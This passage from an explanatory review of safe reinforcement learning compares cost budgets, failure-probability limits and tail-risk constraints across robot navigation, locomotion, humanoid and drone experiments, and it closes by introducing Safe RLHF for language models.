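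In Chen and colleagues' first task, an agent must cross a square map with five obstacles and reach a goal within 20 steps. Its reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal. They trained it for 250,000 episodes with a required safety of 95%, and repeated the training five times. With both versions of the gradient, the agent's safety settled near the required level and its reward was about the same, but the actor-critic version converged faster and varied less between runs.

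Chen and colleagues then compared the two targets by training agents with fixed penalties. One group of agents received a bonus for every safe step, which is equivalent to a penalty for every unsafe one. The other group received the bonus only if the whole episode was safe. They varied the size of the bonus and measured reward and the share of fully safe episodes over 500 test episodes. For the same share of safe episodes, the agents with the whole-episode bonus generally earned more reward. The comparison is fairly clean because it covers a range of safety levels and doesn't depend on choosing equivalent limits for the two targets.

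A second test used a map with a single large obstacle, 100-step episodes and a policy with far fewer parameters. The whole-episode bonus again did better. The theoretical bound on the lost reward shrank as the required safety rose on the first map, but not noticeably on the second, where the simpler policy made safety harder to achieve.

The lunar landing task uses a standard simulator in which a craft fires its thrusters to land on a pad. Chen and colleagues added a speed limit of 0.9 that applies throughout the descent, for up to 1,000 steps. They trained each method ten times and tested every policy on 200 landings.

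| Training | Landings that stayed within the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Accumulated cost | 89.0% |
| Failure probability, first version | 93.3% |
| Failure probability, actor-critic | 95.3% |

Only the actor-critic version reached the required 95% on average. Its reward was close to that of the unconstrained agent, which scored above the 200 points needed to solve the task. The accumulated-cost method and the first failure-probability method earned lower rewards, which were similar to each other.

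The failure-probability target did better here, but the 89.0% is hard to interpret. To guarantee 95% safety, the budget would have to limit the accumulated-cost policies to an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per landing. They failed on 11% of landings, so they averaged at least 0.11 unsafe steps, more than twice that limit. Either Chen and colleagues gave them a looser budget, or training didn't meet the strict one. The two failure-probability methods also differ by 2 percentage points despite having the same target, so the quality of the gradient estimate matters too.

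The third test used two driving tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments where a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table gives means and spreads.

| Task and training | Reward | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, no constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59% ± 14.00 |
| Point robot, accumulated cost | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39% ± 14.43 |
| Point robot, failure probability | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30% ± 5.34 |
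| Car robot, no constraint | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88% ± 39.94 |
| Car robot, accumulated cost | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38% ± 29.81 |
| Car robot, failure probability | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06% ± 2.02 |

For the point robot, the two constrained methods differ in reward by much less than the spread. The car robot's reward nearly doubled under the failure-probability method, but a few bad runs may have strongly affected its safety figures. If nine runs in ten were about 99.3% safe and the tenth was never safe, the result would almost exactly match the reported mean of 89.38% and spread of 29.81.

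It is also unclear what "safety" measures in this table. Each method produced ten policies, and each policy had five evaluations, which makes 50 evaluations per method. If an evaluation is one episode, the share of fully safe episodes would have to be a multiple of 2%, and none of the six figures is. The figures may be shares of safe steps, in which case they don't measure failure probability.

The constrained methods also use different learning algorithms. The accumulated-cost agent used DDPG-Lagrangian, an established method with an adjustable penalty, while the failure-probability agent used Chen and colleagues' own actor-critic. The researchers attribute the better result to Theorem 1. The theorem predicts a loss of reward under a strict budget, but it does not explain why the agent with that budget would be less safe.

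### Both targets with the same algorithm

A later experiment removes most of these differences. *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) proposes a constraint that combines the two targets. The agent earns a bonus λ at a step only if that step and the N steps before it were all safe. At N = 0, the agent loses one bonus for each violation, as with accumulated cost. If the window covers the whole episode, the agent can earn only one bonus, and any violation forfeits it.

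With a window of intermediate length, a long violation loses more bonuses than a short one, but less than proportionally. At N = 5, a single unsafe step spoils six windows and ten unsafe steps in a row spoil 15, unless they fall near the start or end of the episode. Of the two routes across the factory yard, Route A has a 10% chance of a ten-step violation, so it loses 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 bonuses on average. Route B has a 50% chance of a one-step violation, so it loses 0.5 × 6 = 3. With N = 0 the losses were 1.0 and 0.5, so even this short window reverses the ranking and makes it agree with the failure probability.

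Chen and Paternain tested the three kinds of bonus on six tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym, another set of simulated environments. In 200-step episodes, a ball or a car had to run down an avenue, drive in a circle or reach a series of goals. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restricts how far the policy can move in one update, for every task except the car's goal-reaching task, where they used TD3. Within each task, the base algorithm and the required safety of 95% were the same for every kind of bonus. Each cell below gives the reward and the share of fully safe episodes.

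| Task | Every safe step (accumulated cost) | Whole episode (failure probability) | Six-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 373.84; 60% | 3.14; 61% | 379.93; 87% |
| Car, run | 240.69; 56% | 71.16; 87% | 230.29; 88% |
| Ball, circle | 103.30; 63% | 18.05; 81% | 142.89; 84% |
| Car, circle | 54.94; 75% | 26.88; 96% | 63.69; 82% |
| Ball, reach | 0.93; 66% | −0.66; 76% | 1.48; 80% |
| Car, reach | 1.18; 89% | 0.01; 97% | 1.69; 88% |

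The pure failure-probability target produced the lower reward in all six tasks. In the ball's running task, it earned less than 1% of the accumulated-cost agent's reward and was no safer in practice. Theorem 1 predicts the reverse for optimal policies, and the likely cause of the discrepancy is the noisy gradient. The pure target did well in the 20-step navigation task, but here a single bonus has to guide 200 steps. It had an advantage in safety, however, especially with the car, where it was the only method to reach 95% in any task.

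The six-step window was safer than accumulated cost in five of the six tasks and earned more reward in five. It never reached the required 95%. The reported variation comes from the end of each training curve, so the table doesn't show how much the results would change if training were repeated.

Together the two papers suggest that the target matters, but that an agent often learns better from a smoother signal than from the exact quantity the designer wants to limit. Chen and Paternain separate the signal from the target. The window determines the feedback at each step, while their algorithm adjusts λ according to whether whole episodes are safe. The designer could instead limit the windowed sum so that the average number of spoiled windows stays below δ, which guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. But one isolated violation spoils six windows, so its probability could then be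 at most about δ/6. For such violations, the guaranteed limit is stricter with a medium window than with the shortest or longest one.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) blends the targets in another way. Each violation multiplies the reward the agent can still earn by a factor below 1. If the factor is close to 0, the first violation removes nearly all of that reward, so the measure behaves like failure probability. If it is close to 1, the loss is roughly proportional to the total cost. Milosevic and colleagues show that this measure doesn't generally determine the accumulated cost, although it does if the total cost follows an exponential distribution. They consider budgets natural for quantities such as fuel, and their own measure better for signs that a robot's gait is deteriorating.

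The noise may be a weakness of the learning method rather than the target. Lu and Yi study agents that first estimate a model of the environment and then plan with it. Their method keeps a table of the probability of exceeding the cost threshold from each state, given the remaining budget. The same samples can check every candidate policy, so no policy needs its own test episodes. With finitely many states, the number of samples needed to estimate reward accurately depends on the horizon and the desired accuracy in the same way as without a constraint, but certifying safety near the limit requires more samples. The result assumes a planner that can solve the resulting problem, which may take a very long time, so it doesn't yet help with a humanoid robot.

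### Humanoids and drones

In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) extended a training method for accumulated cost to cover failure probability as well. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) introduced an early version in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, meant to return a safe policy whenever training stops, and tested it on a navigation problem. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) developed the update rule that the Caltech group uses.

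The Caltech group's gradient works for any bounded function g of the whole trajectory:

gradient of E[g] = E[Σₜ (g − bₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

If g is the total cost, this is the usual gradient for accumulated cost. If g is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 for a failed one, and the baseline bₜ is zero, it is Chen and colleagues' formula. The baseline can be any number that depends only on what happened before the agent chose its action at step t. It doesn't change the estimate's average, but a good choice makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose that, before acting, the agent had a 90% chance of finishing safely. A baseline of 0.9 then gives the action a weight of 0.1 in a safe trajectory and −0.9 in a failed one, so failed trajectories also inform the estimate.

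The update rule checks each step of training before taking it. Let V be the amount by which the current policy exceeds its limit, so that V ≤ 0 means the policy is within it. Among all parameter changes ξ, the method chooses the one closest to the ordinary reward-raising step that satisfies:

αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2) × ‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

The term ∇V · ξ predicts how the change will affect safety, and the squared term allows for error in that prediction when the step is large. A policy well within its limit can trade some of its safety margin for reward. At the limit, V is 0, and the rule allows only changes that are predicted to improve safety, or no change at all. If no change satisfies the condition, the method moves directly towards safety. This rule is meant to prevent the policy from breaking the limit, whereas an algorithm that adjusts λ lets the policy break it and corrects it afterwards.

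With exact values and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit stays there throughout training. In practice, the agent must estimate V and its gradient from sampled episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, V then stays below a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes. If the policy starts outside the limit, the excess shrinks towards this margin by a factor of 1 − αh per update, where h is the step size. To meet the original limit exactly, a designer can tighten it by the size of the margin.

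Mestres and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and a Crazyflie, a small drone. The theory covers a limit on failure probability, but none of the robots trained under one. The group found that this constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its feedback is sparse. They instead limited a discounted accumulated cost, with a budget derived from a target failure probability of 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. They also smoothed the cost so that the robot gains a little by staying further from the edge of the safe region.

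For each humanoid task, the group trained a separate policy in simulation, with episodes of 500 steps lasting 10 seconds:

- In walking, the robot's base had to stay at least 0.67 metres high and within set angles of tilt, and its centre of pressure had to stay within the area supported by its feet.
- In squatting, the base had to stay at least 0.4 metres high.
- In crawling, the base and head had to stay below 0.2 metres, a limit that the group tightened from 0.3 metres during training.

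The result curves show the share of episodes with at least one violation, averaged over five training runs. This share is the failure probability, even though the robots trained under a different constraint. In walking, the new method had far fewer violations than ordinary PPO and eventually earned a comparable reward. In squatting and crawling, unlike ordinary PPO, it learned the motions while respecting the height limits.

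The squatting task has the broadest comparison. The new method was safer and earned more reward than constrained policy optimization, an established accumulated-cost algorithm. It was also safer than PPO with an adjustable λ, which earned a very similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as the new method when the penalty weight was well chosen, but the right weight varied a lot between tasks. All of these methods penalise or limit a cost added up over steps, so the comparison is between algorithms and gives little evidence about which target is better.

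The drone had to hover at a point that moved every 5 seconds, while keeping 0.1 metres away from obstacles and from the edge of the arena. Some obstacles flew towards it. The new method kept the violation rate low throughout training and earned a return comparable to PPO's, which PPO raised by sacrificing safety. PPO already had penalties for coming too close or colliding, and raising them made its training unstable.

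The policies for both robots then worked on real hardware without further training. The drone avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. These demonstrations don't establish a failure rate of 5% or 10% on hardware.

### The gap between the guarantee and the robots

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet several of the theory's conditions, including those on the step size and the number of episodes per update. The required number of episodes grows with the number of parameters, and the squatting policy has more than 160,000. Suppose every component of each gradient sample lies between −1 and 1, the designer tolerates a sampling error of 0.1 in the gradient, and the guarantee should hold with 95% probability over the squatting experiment's roughly 6,000 updates. The formula then requires more than 800 million episodes per update. The experiment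 used 4,096 simulated robots, each running for 24 steps between updates.

The guaranteed recovery from an unsafe start is also slow. In the humanoid experiments α was 0.00002 and h was 0.5, so the guaranteed reduction is a thousandth of a percent per update, or about 6% over 6,000 updates. The policies became safe much faster than that, so the theorem can't be the reason to trust these particular robots. This is consistent with the group's remark that the bounds are loose compared with the safety they observed.

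The experiments use learned critics and several optimisation steps per update, which bias the estimates and widen the gap further. The group has no tight bound on this bias. The crawling limit also changed during training, while the theorem assumes it is fixed.

### What discounting does to the limit

The robots' constraint uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a violation at step t counts 0.99ᵗ times as much as one at the start. That is 37% at step 100 and about 0.7% at step 500. Researchers discount partly because it makes learning more stable, and Mestres and colleagues report better practical performance with γ below 1.

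*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) illustrates a common way to convert a real-world limit into a discounted one. If at most 10% of steps may be dangerous and γ is 0.99, the discounted budget is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The conversion assumes that violations are spread evenly over time. If they are not, an agent could commit no violations for 230 steps, commit one at every step after that, and still stay within the budget.

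An appendix to the Caltech paper works out what discounting does to the failure probability. Without it, a budget of δ expected unsafe steps keeps the failure probability to at most δ. With discounting, the guarantee weakens to:

P(failure) ≤ δ × κ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over all steps

For episodes of 500 steps, κ is about 1.3 at γ = 0.999, so a target of 10% becomes a guarantee of about 13%. At γ = 0.99, κ is about 30, and the guarantee for the humanoid is that the failure probability is at most 3, which is true of every policy. A tighter proof would not fix this, because a robot that commits violations in the last two steps of every episode has a failure probability of 1 and still meets the constraint. Before smoothing, the discounted budget for a whole episode is about 0.020, and those two violations use only about 0.013 of it. Dividing the budget by κ restores the guarantee,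 but makes the constraint 30 times as strict for violations at the start of an episode.

The training code reduces this problem but also departs from the constraint in the theory. Each simulated robot runs for only 24 or 32 steps between updates. For every step in that segment, the program adds up the discounted costs from there to the segment's end, then averages these sums. A violation late in a segment enters more of the sums than an early one, but a segment can start at any point in an episode. On average, a violation at step 500 therefore counts about as much as one at step 100. The result is close to a limit on the share of unsafe steps, which is a better stand-in for the failure probability than the discounted sum over a whole episode.

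The short segments prevent the safety gradient from linking an action to a violation that occurs after the segment ends, because the program adds no estimate of what happens then. A segment of 24 steps lasts about half a second for the squatting and crawling humanoids and about a quarter of a second for the drone. The drone's smoothed cost partly makes up for this limit by including the predicted distance to obstacles over the next half-second.

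Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, address this mismatch between short segments and limits on full episodes. If thousands of simulations start together, every segment in a batch comes from the same part of the episode, and the measured cost may be far from typical. Lim and Yoo stagger the starts so that each batch mixes early, middle and late segments, which they use to estimate the full episode's cost. They also tighten the limit to allow for errors in that estimate. In Safety Gym tasks, their method performed about as well as training without massive parallelism and took much less time.

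## Safety-Gymnasium: an accumulated-cost budget and the worst episodes

Chen and colleagues compared the two targets on Safety Gym tasks, which come from a family of benchmarks built around accumulated cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt and enlarged it in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), and compared 16 algorithms on 54 tasks. Their standard budget is a cost of 25 per episode, and their tables report each algorithm's mean cost against it.

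### What a budget of 25 permits

In each navigation task, a simulated robot drives to several goals in turn, presses several buttons in turn or pushes a box to several positions in turn. The arena's layout changes at random before every episode. A task's name combines the robot, the job and the difficulty level. In PointGoal1, for example, a simple robot called Point drives to goals, and the difficulty is level 1. Level 2 has more obstacles.

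Depending on the task, the robot can incur a cost by entering a hazard, touching a fragile vase or a pillar, pressing the wrong button, or getting in the way of a moving object. Each kind of violation adds 1 to the cost at every step where it occurs. In PointGoal1 only hazards count, so an episode's cost is the number of steps the robot spends inside one. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body with legs earns reward for running, and every step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost.

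An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so with a budget of 25 the robot can violate the constraint in 2.5% of them on average. The budget doesn't limit the failure probability, and it limits the worst episodes only loosely. If nine episodes in ten have zero cost, the rest can have a cost of 250 each. A policy can even stay inside a hazard for the whole of one episode in 40, provided it never enters one in the other 39.

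Counting the time steps the robot spends inside these hazards is a natural way to score them, because they are circles on the floor that it can drive through undamaged. This measure would be less suitable for a stairwell, where a single fall could damage the robot.

### How accumulated cost became the usual target

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO, an algorithm that brought accumulated-cost limits to large neural-network policies. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay close to the current policy and have an estimated expected cost within the budget. Staying close keeps the estimates reasonably accurate, which allows a bound on how far one update can overshoot the budget. If no nearby policy meets the budget, CPO reduces the cost first.

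Two years later, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to specify safety. They argued that designers should keep safety separate from task reward, because nobody can know before training which penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. They also pointed out that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further brings no useful gain. Unlike a fixed penalty, a limit on cost can represent that point.

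These are good reasons to use a limit, but they apply equally to a limit on failure probability. Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints and CVaR as extensions. Safety Gym supplies only the cost of each step, so a designer can choose any constraint. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues limited the expected sum of costs, as was already usual, and later benchmarks did the same.

They come closest to arguing for adding costs up when they discuss how to measure safety during training. They say that equal total costs typically carry equal risk, which is true if every unsafe step has the same, independent chance of causing harm. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. That goal is closer to a limit on failure probability than to a cost budget.

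CPO did poorly at staying within the cost budget on the new benchmark. Averaged over 18 tasks, its overrun was 59% of an unconstrained agent's, compared with 2% to 3% for algorithms with an adjustable penalty weight. However, CPO kept 78% of the unconstrained agent's reward, while the other algorithms kept 24% to 33%.

### The worst tenth of episodes

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming of Iowa State University measured how much cost varies between episodes. They trained five standard algorithms with a cost budget of 25. Three, SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, add a penalty with an adjustable weight to an ordinary learning algorithm. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, solve a constrained problem at each update.

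After training, they ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and computed the CVaR of the episode costs. For a fraction α of episodes, the definition is:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. With α = 0.1 and 100 episodes, CVaR is the average cost of the ten episodes with the highest costs. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if this average is at most 25.

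The table gives their results, averaged over one to four training runs. The last column follows from the two before it, because the overall mean is a tenth of the CVaR plus nine tenths of the average cost of the other episodes.

| Task and algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth (CVaR) | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
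| PointGoal1, FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| PointGoal1, CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PointGoal2, TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| PointGoal2, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| PointButton1, FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| PointButton1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

In the worst tenth of episodes, the accumulated cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, and no policy was tail-safe. But eight of the nine entries also had a mean cost over budget, so those eight aren't evidence of what happens when an agent meets it. In seven of them, the mean was over budget even without the worst tenth of episodes.

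The three high-return entries on PointGoal1 look almost unconstrained. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, unconstrained PPO had a return of 26.3 and a mean cost of 48.2 on this task. Their TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 19.0 and a mean cost of 22.9, so an agent can meet the budget and still do useful work. The two groups' training set-ups differ, but much of the excess cost of Tetteh and Fleming's agents is probably due to failed optimisation.

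CPO on PointGoal1 is the clear case of an agent that kept its mean cost within budget but had a bad tail. Its mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of all the cost. Since these figures average three runs, a single bad run could have contributed much of the tail. In a later experiment in the same paper, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76 on PointPush1, and the reported spread is small enough that all three runs must have had a CVaR of at least about 50. Both agents performed their tasks poorly, though. CPO's return was about a ninth of the best return among the other algorithms, and SAC-Lagrangian's was zero.

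The agents chose actions partly at random during training but always took the average action in the test, so the tested policy is not exactly the one the algorithm constrained.

### Four kinds of stricter constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, where hazards are dense. They made 38 training runs with four families of method:

- Feasibility gating trains a critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the agent pursues reward where the critic predicts safety and minimises the predicted violation elsewhere.
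- Budget as state tells the agent how much of the episode's budget remains and replaces its reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.
- A tail-driven penalty weight rises and falls with the costs of the worst recent episodes instead of the mean.
- A quantile critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost from each state, and the agent pays a penalty for the upper part of it.

All four families failed in the same way. As the pressure towards safety increased, return fell towards zero, but the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. The two families tested on PointButton1 had a CVaR between 200 and 420. Only penalty weights near zero kept a high return, and the mean costs at those weights were far over budget.

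The tail-driven method had little information to work with. It used the ten most recent episodes, so the worst tenth was a single episode.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go. That could explain why safe policies have low returns, but not why policies with zero return are still unsafe. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that starts on clear ground and stays there has a cost of zero. Agents can learn to do this. In Ji and colleagues' results for a four-legged robot on the harder Goal task, seven of eight constrained algorithms had a cost of zero and a return below 0.1, compared with a return of 42 for the unconstrained agent. So a tail-safe policy probably existed in PointGoal1, at least at zero return, but training did not find it.

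### Why locomotion was different

The same budget was much easier to meet in the locomotion tasks than in the navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, which explores using optimistic estimates of reward and cost but trains its policy to limit the predicted upper tail of cost. It was tail-safe in every run on three of the four locomotion tasks, and in four of five runs on the other. On four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor either of the two standard algorithms they tested was ever tail-safe on average.

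The locomotion results don't depend on a tail-sensitive target, as two of the tasks show:

| Method | HalfCheetah: return; CVaR | Hopper: return; CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, budget 25 | 3,255; 597 | 1,164; 97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, lower training budget | 1,693; 0 | 1,000; 0 |
| OQ-SAC, penalty on tail cost | 2,868; 0 | 877; 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, penalty on mean cost | 2,948; 0 | 1,246; 0.5 |

The lower budgets were 10 for HalfCheetah and 5 for Hopper, each tried in a single run. OQ-SAC remained tail-safe in every run when the researchers replaced its tail penalty with a penalty on mean cost. An accumulated-cost target can therefore produce a safe tail if the agent can avoid nearly all cost without giving up much reward. A runner can do this in every episode by slowing down slightly, but a navigating robot faces a new layout each time. Ji and colleagues also found that performance fluctuated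 more in navigation than in the speed-limit tasks, and attributed this to randomness.

Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that the tail can be controlled when safe episodes with high return are common. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 HalfCheetah episodes, with a median return of 2,931, but in only 7% of PointButton1 episodes. The explanation partly describes success without giving its cause, because a policy with a safe tail necessarily has many safe episodes.

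They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one run for each setting. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With two hazards, the robot earned nothing and 94% of its episodes were within budget, but its CVaR was 116. The six episodes over budget must have cost at least 177 each on average.

The two-hazard run shows how CVaR differs from a probability. A CVaR of at most 25 guarantees that no more than a tenth of episodes exceed 25, but CVaR can exceed 25 even when no more than a tenth of episodes do, if those episodes have very high costs. CVaR also doesn't measure the chance of at least one violation. For example, a policy that spends exactly 25 steps in a hazard in every episode is tail-safe, even though its failure probability is 1.

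### Failure as an overspent budget

A designer who accepts some cost in each episode but wants few bad episodes can redefine failure. Instead of any violation, failure becomes an episode whose total cost C exceeds its budget d:

maximise E[R] subject to P(C > d) ≤ ε

Lu and Yi study this threshold constraint. With d = 25, an episode with 25 unsafe steps counts as a success, while episodes with 26 and 1,000 unsafe steps both count as failures.

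The usual limit of 25 on mean cost barely restricts the probability that an episode's cost exceeds 25. A policy with a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and zero in the rest still meets the limit, because its mean is just under 25. To guarantee that at most 2% of episodes exceed 25 by limiting only the mean, the designer would have to lower the limit to about 0.5. Three recent methods try to control costs above the budget more directly.

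#### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for the strictest version, in which no episode exceeds its budget. They add the remaining budget, z, to the state the agent observes. Without discounting, z starts at 1 and each step's cost c lowers it by c/d, where d is the budget. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least 0 and a fixed penalty at every step while z is below 0. Any standard algorithm can then train the agent, with no penalty weight to adjust.

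The remaining budget, z, is a more detailed version of the safety flag. It lets the agent act boldly when it has budget to spare and carefully when it doesn't. In a double-pendulum test, an agent that did not observe z left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task.

In the same test, the starting position was the only source of randomness in the environment. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian still met the limit only on average, by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The Sauté agent kept to the budget from all of them and had the best overall performance.

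In theory, the guarantee needs an infinite penalty. With a finite one, the agent may still gain by exceeding the budget if the reward is large enough, especially late in an episode, when the penalty applies to fewer steps. Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of bad episodes in the pendulum task, but that some returned at penalties of 10,000 or more, probably for numerical reasons. In Safety Gym, a few episodes still went over budget, and in a few others the agent neglected the task to stay safe.

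Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100. Because the budget is just the starting value of a state variable, they could then set it at test time without retraining.

#### Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow a small probability of overspending, 2% in their main experiments. Estimating such a probability directly is difficult, because a batch of 100 episodes contains only about two failures when the policy is at the limit. Their method, Canary, instead uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost, which every episode with a cost helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality then bounds the probability of overspending for any distribution with those two values:

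P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²), when μ < d

To limit the chance of exceeding the budget to 2%, Canary requires the budget to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough. Canary is very conservative, but assuming a normal distribution would be dangerous. In a version of PointGoal with a budget of 100, the budget ended up about five standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding it would be below one in a million, but the measured rate was about 1%.

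| Method, PointGoal | Overspent episodes | Runs that met the 2% limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| CPO, direct estimate | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PPO with a CVaR limit | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |

Here the CVaR version of CPO was as reliable as Canary and earned more. Canary's advantage was larger in the other two tasks. In a running task with a battery budget, Canary met the limit in all 30 runs but earned only 6% of the unconstrained reward. No other method met the limit in more than 3% of runs. In a small grid world with icy tiles, Canary met the limit in 87% of runs, against 53% for the next best method.

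Canary also differs from a method with a safety flag in how it treats an agent that has already taken unsafe steps. It has to estimate the average squared cost. The first unsafe step in an episode adds 1 to the squared cost and the 26th adds 51. Because each violation adds more than the last, the agent has a growing incentive to leave the hazard.

#### SteinGate

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the new definition of failure explicit. It divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1, so every over-budget episode counts the same. It then compares recent costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable, which specifies what share of episodes should have zero cost, what share may exceed the budget, and how the remaining costs should be spread between zero and the budget.

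The comparison produces an upper bound on the risk. If the bound is low enough, the agent uses its next update only to improve reward. Otherwise, it uses the update only to reduce cost. No update trades one against the other, so a large reward can't outweigh the safety term.

The table shows results from the final fifth of training. Return is the average over only the episodes that stayed within the budget of 25. EVO models extreme costs statistically, and Simmer is a variant of Sauté that changes the budget gradually during training.

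| Method | PointGoal1: within budget; return | PointCircle1: within budget; return |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8%; 19.21 | 77.5%; 47.16 |
| EVO | 98.8%; 3.68 | 99.0%; 44.27 |
| Sauté | 56.3%; 14.26 | 99.2%; 41.25 |
| Simmer | 85.8%; 12.33 | 91.5%; 40.80 |
| SteinGate | 98.7%; 9.77 | 99.2%; 46.15 |

In PointCircle1, where the robot follows a circle without crossing a boundary, SteinGate's return was only 2% lower than CPO's. In PointGoal1, it was about half of CPO's. Sauté is meant to keep every episode within budget, but little more than half of its PointGoal1 episodes stayed within it.

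SteinGate's result on PointGoal1 is compatible with that of Tetteh and Fleming, who found no tail-safe policy on that task. Chemingui and colleagues trained for 10 million steps instead of 1 million, and they measured the share of episodes that exceeded the budget rather than the average cost of the worst tenth. If the 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes that exceeded the budget had violated the constraint at every step, the worst tenth would have had an average cost of at least 130. Tetteh and Fleming's negative result applies to the methods and training lengths they tried, and whether SteinGate is tail-safe by their definition remains open.

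### What a larger budget buys

These methods are easier to train than methods that strictly limit failure probability, partly because they tolerate some violations. Canary's estimates are steady as long as many episodes have some cost. If any violation counted as a failure, a policy that met the 2% limit would have a cost in at most 2% of its episodes. According to Tangri and Calliess's analysis, the noise in Canary's estimates depends on the share of episodes with a cost, so the estimates would then be about as noisy as a direct count of failures.

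## Language models trained under a limit on harm

A language model writes its response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used so far, the model is the policy, each token is an action and a complete response is a trajectory. Methods that limit harm usually score only the finished response, so each trajectory has a single cost. If that cost were 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the average cost would equal the failure probability. But Safe RLHF, which most of the later methods build on, gives harmless responses negative costs, so the two targets differ even with one cost per response.

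### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to write responses with high predicted rewards. A single preference score can hide a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness and brought constrained reinforcement learning into RLHF.

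Crowdworkers first label each response as safe or unsafe, and it counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, according to the Bradley–Terry model of preferences:

P(people prefer response A to response B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

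The function σ converts any number into a probability. A cost model, C, learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way and gives more harmful responses higher scores. It also learns from the safety labels, which push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero.

The language model is then trained to solve the accumulated-cost problem, with averages taken over both the prompts and its possible responses. Dai and colleagues state a stricter goal, that every response should have a cost of at most zero. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. The algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ during training according to the recent average cost. Another term discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point, which helps preserve the quality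 of its language.

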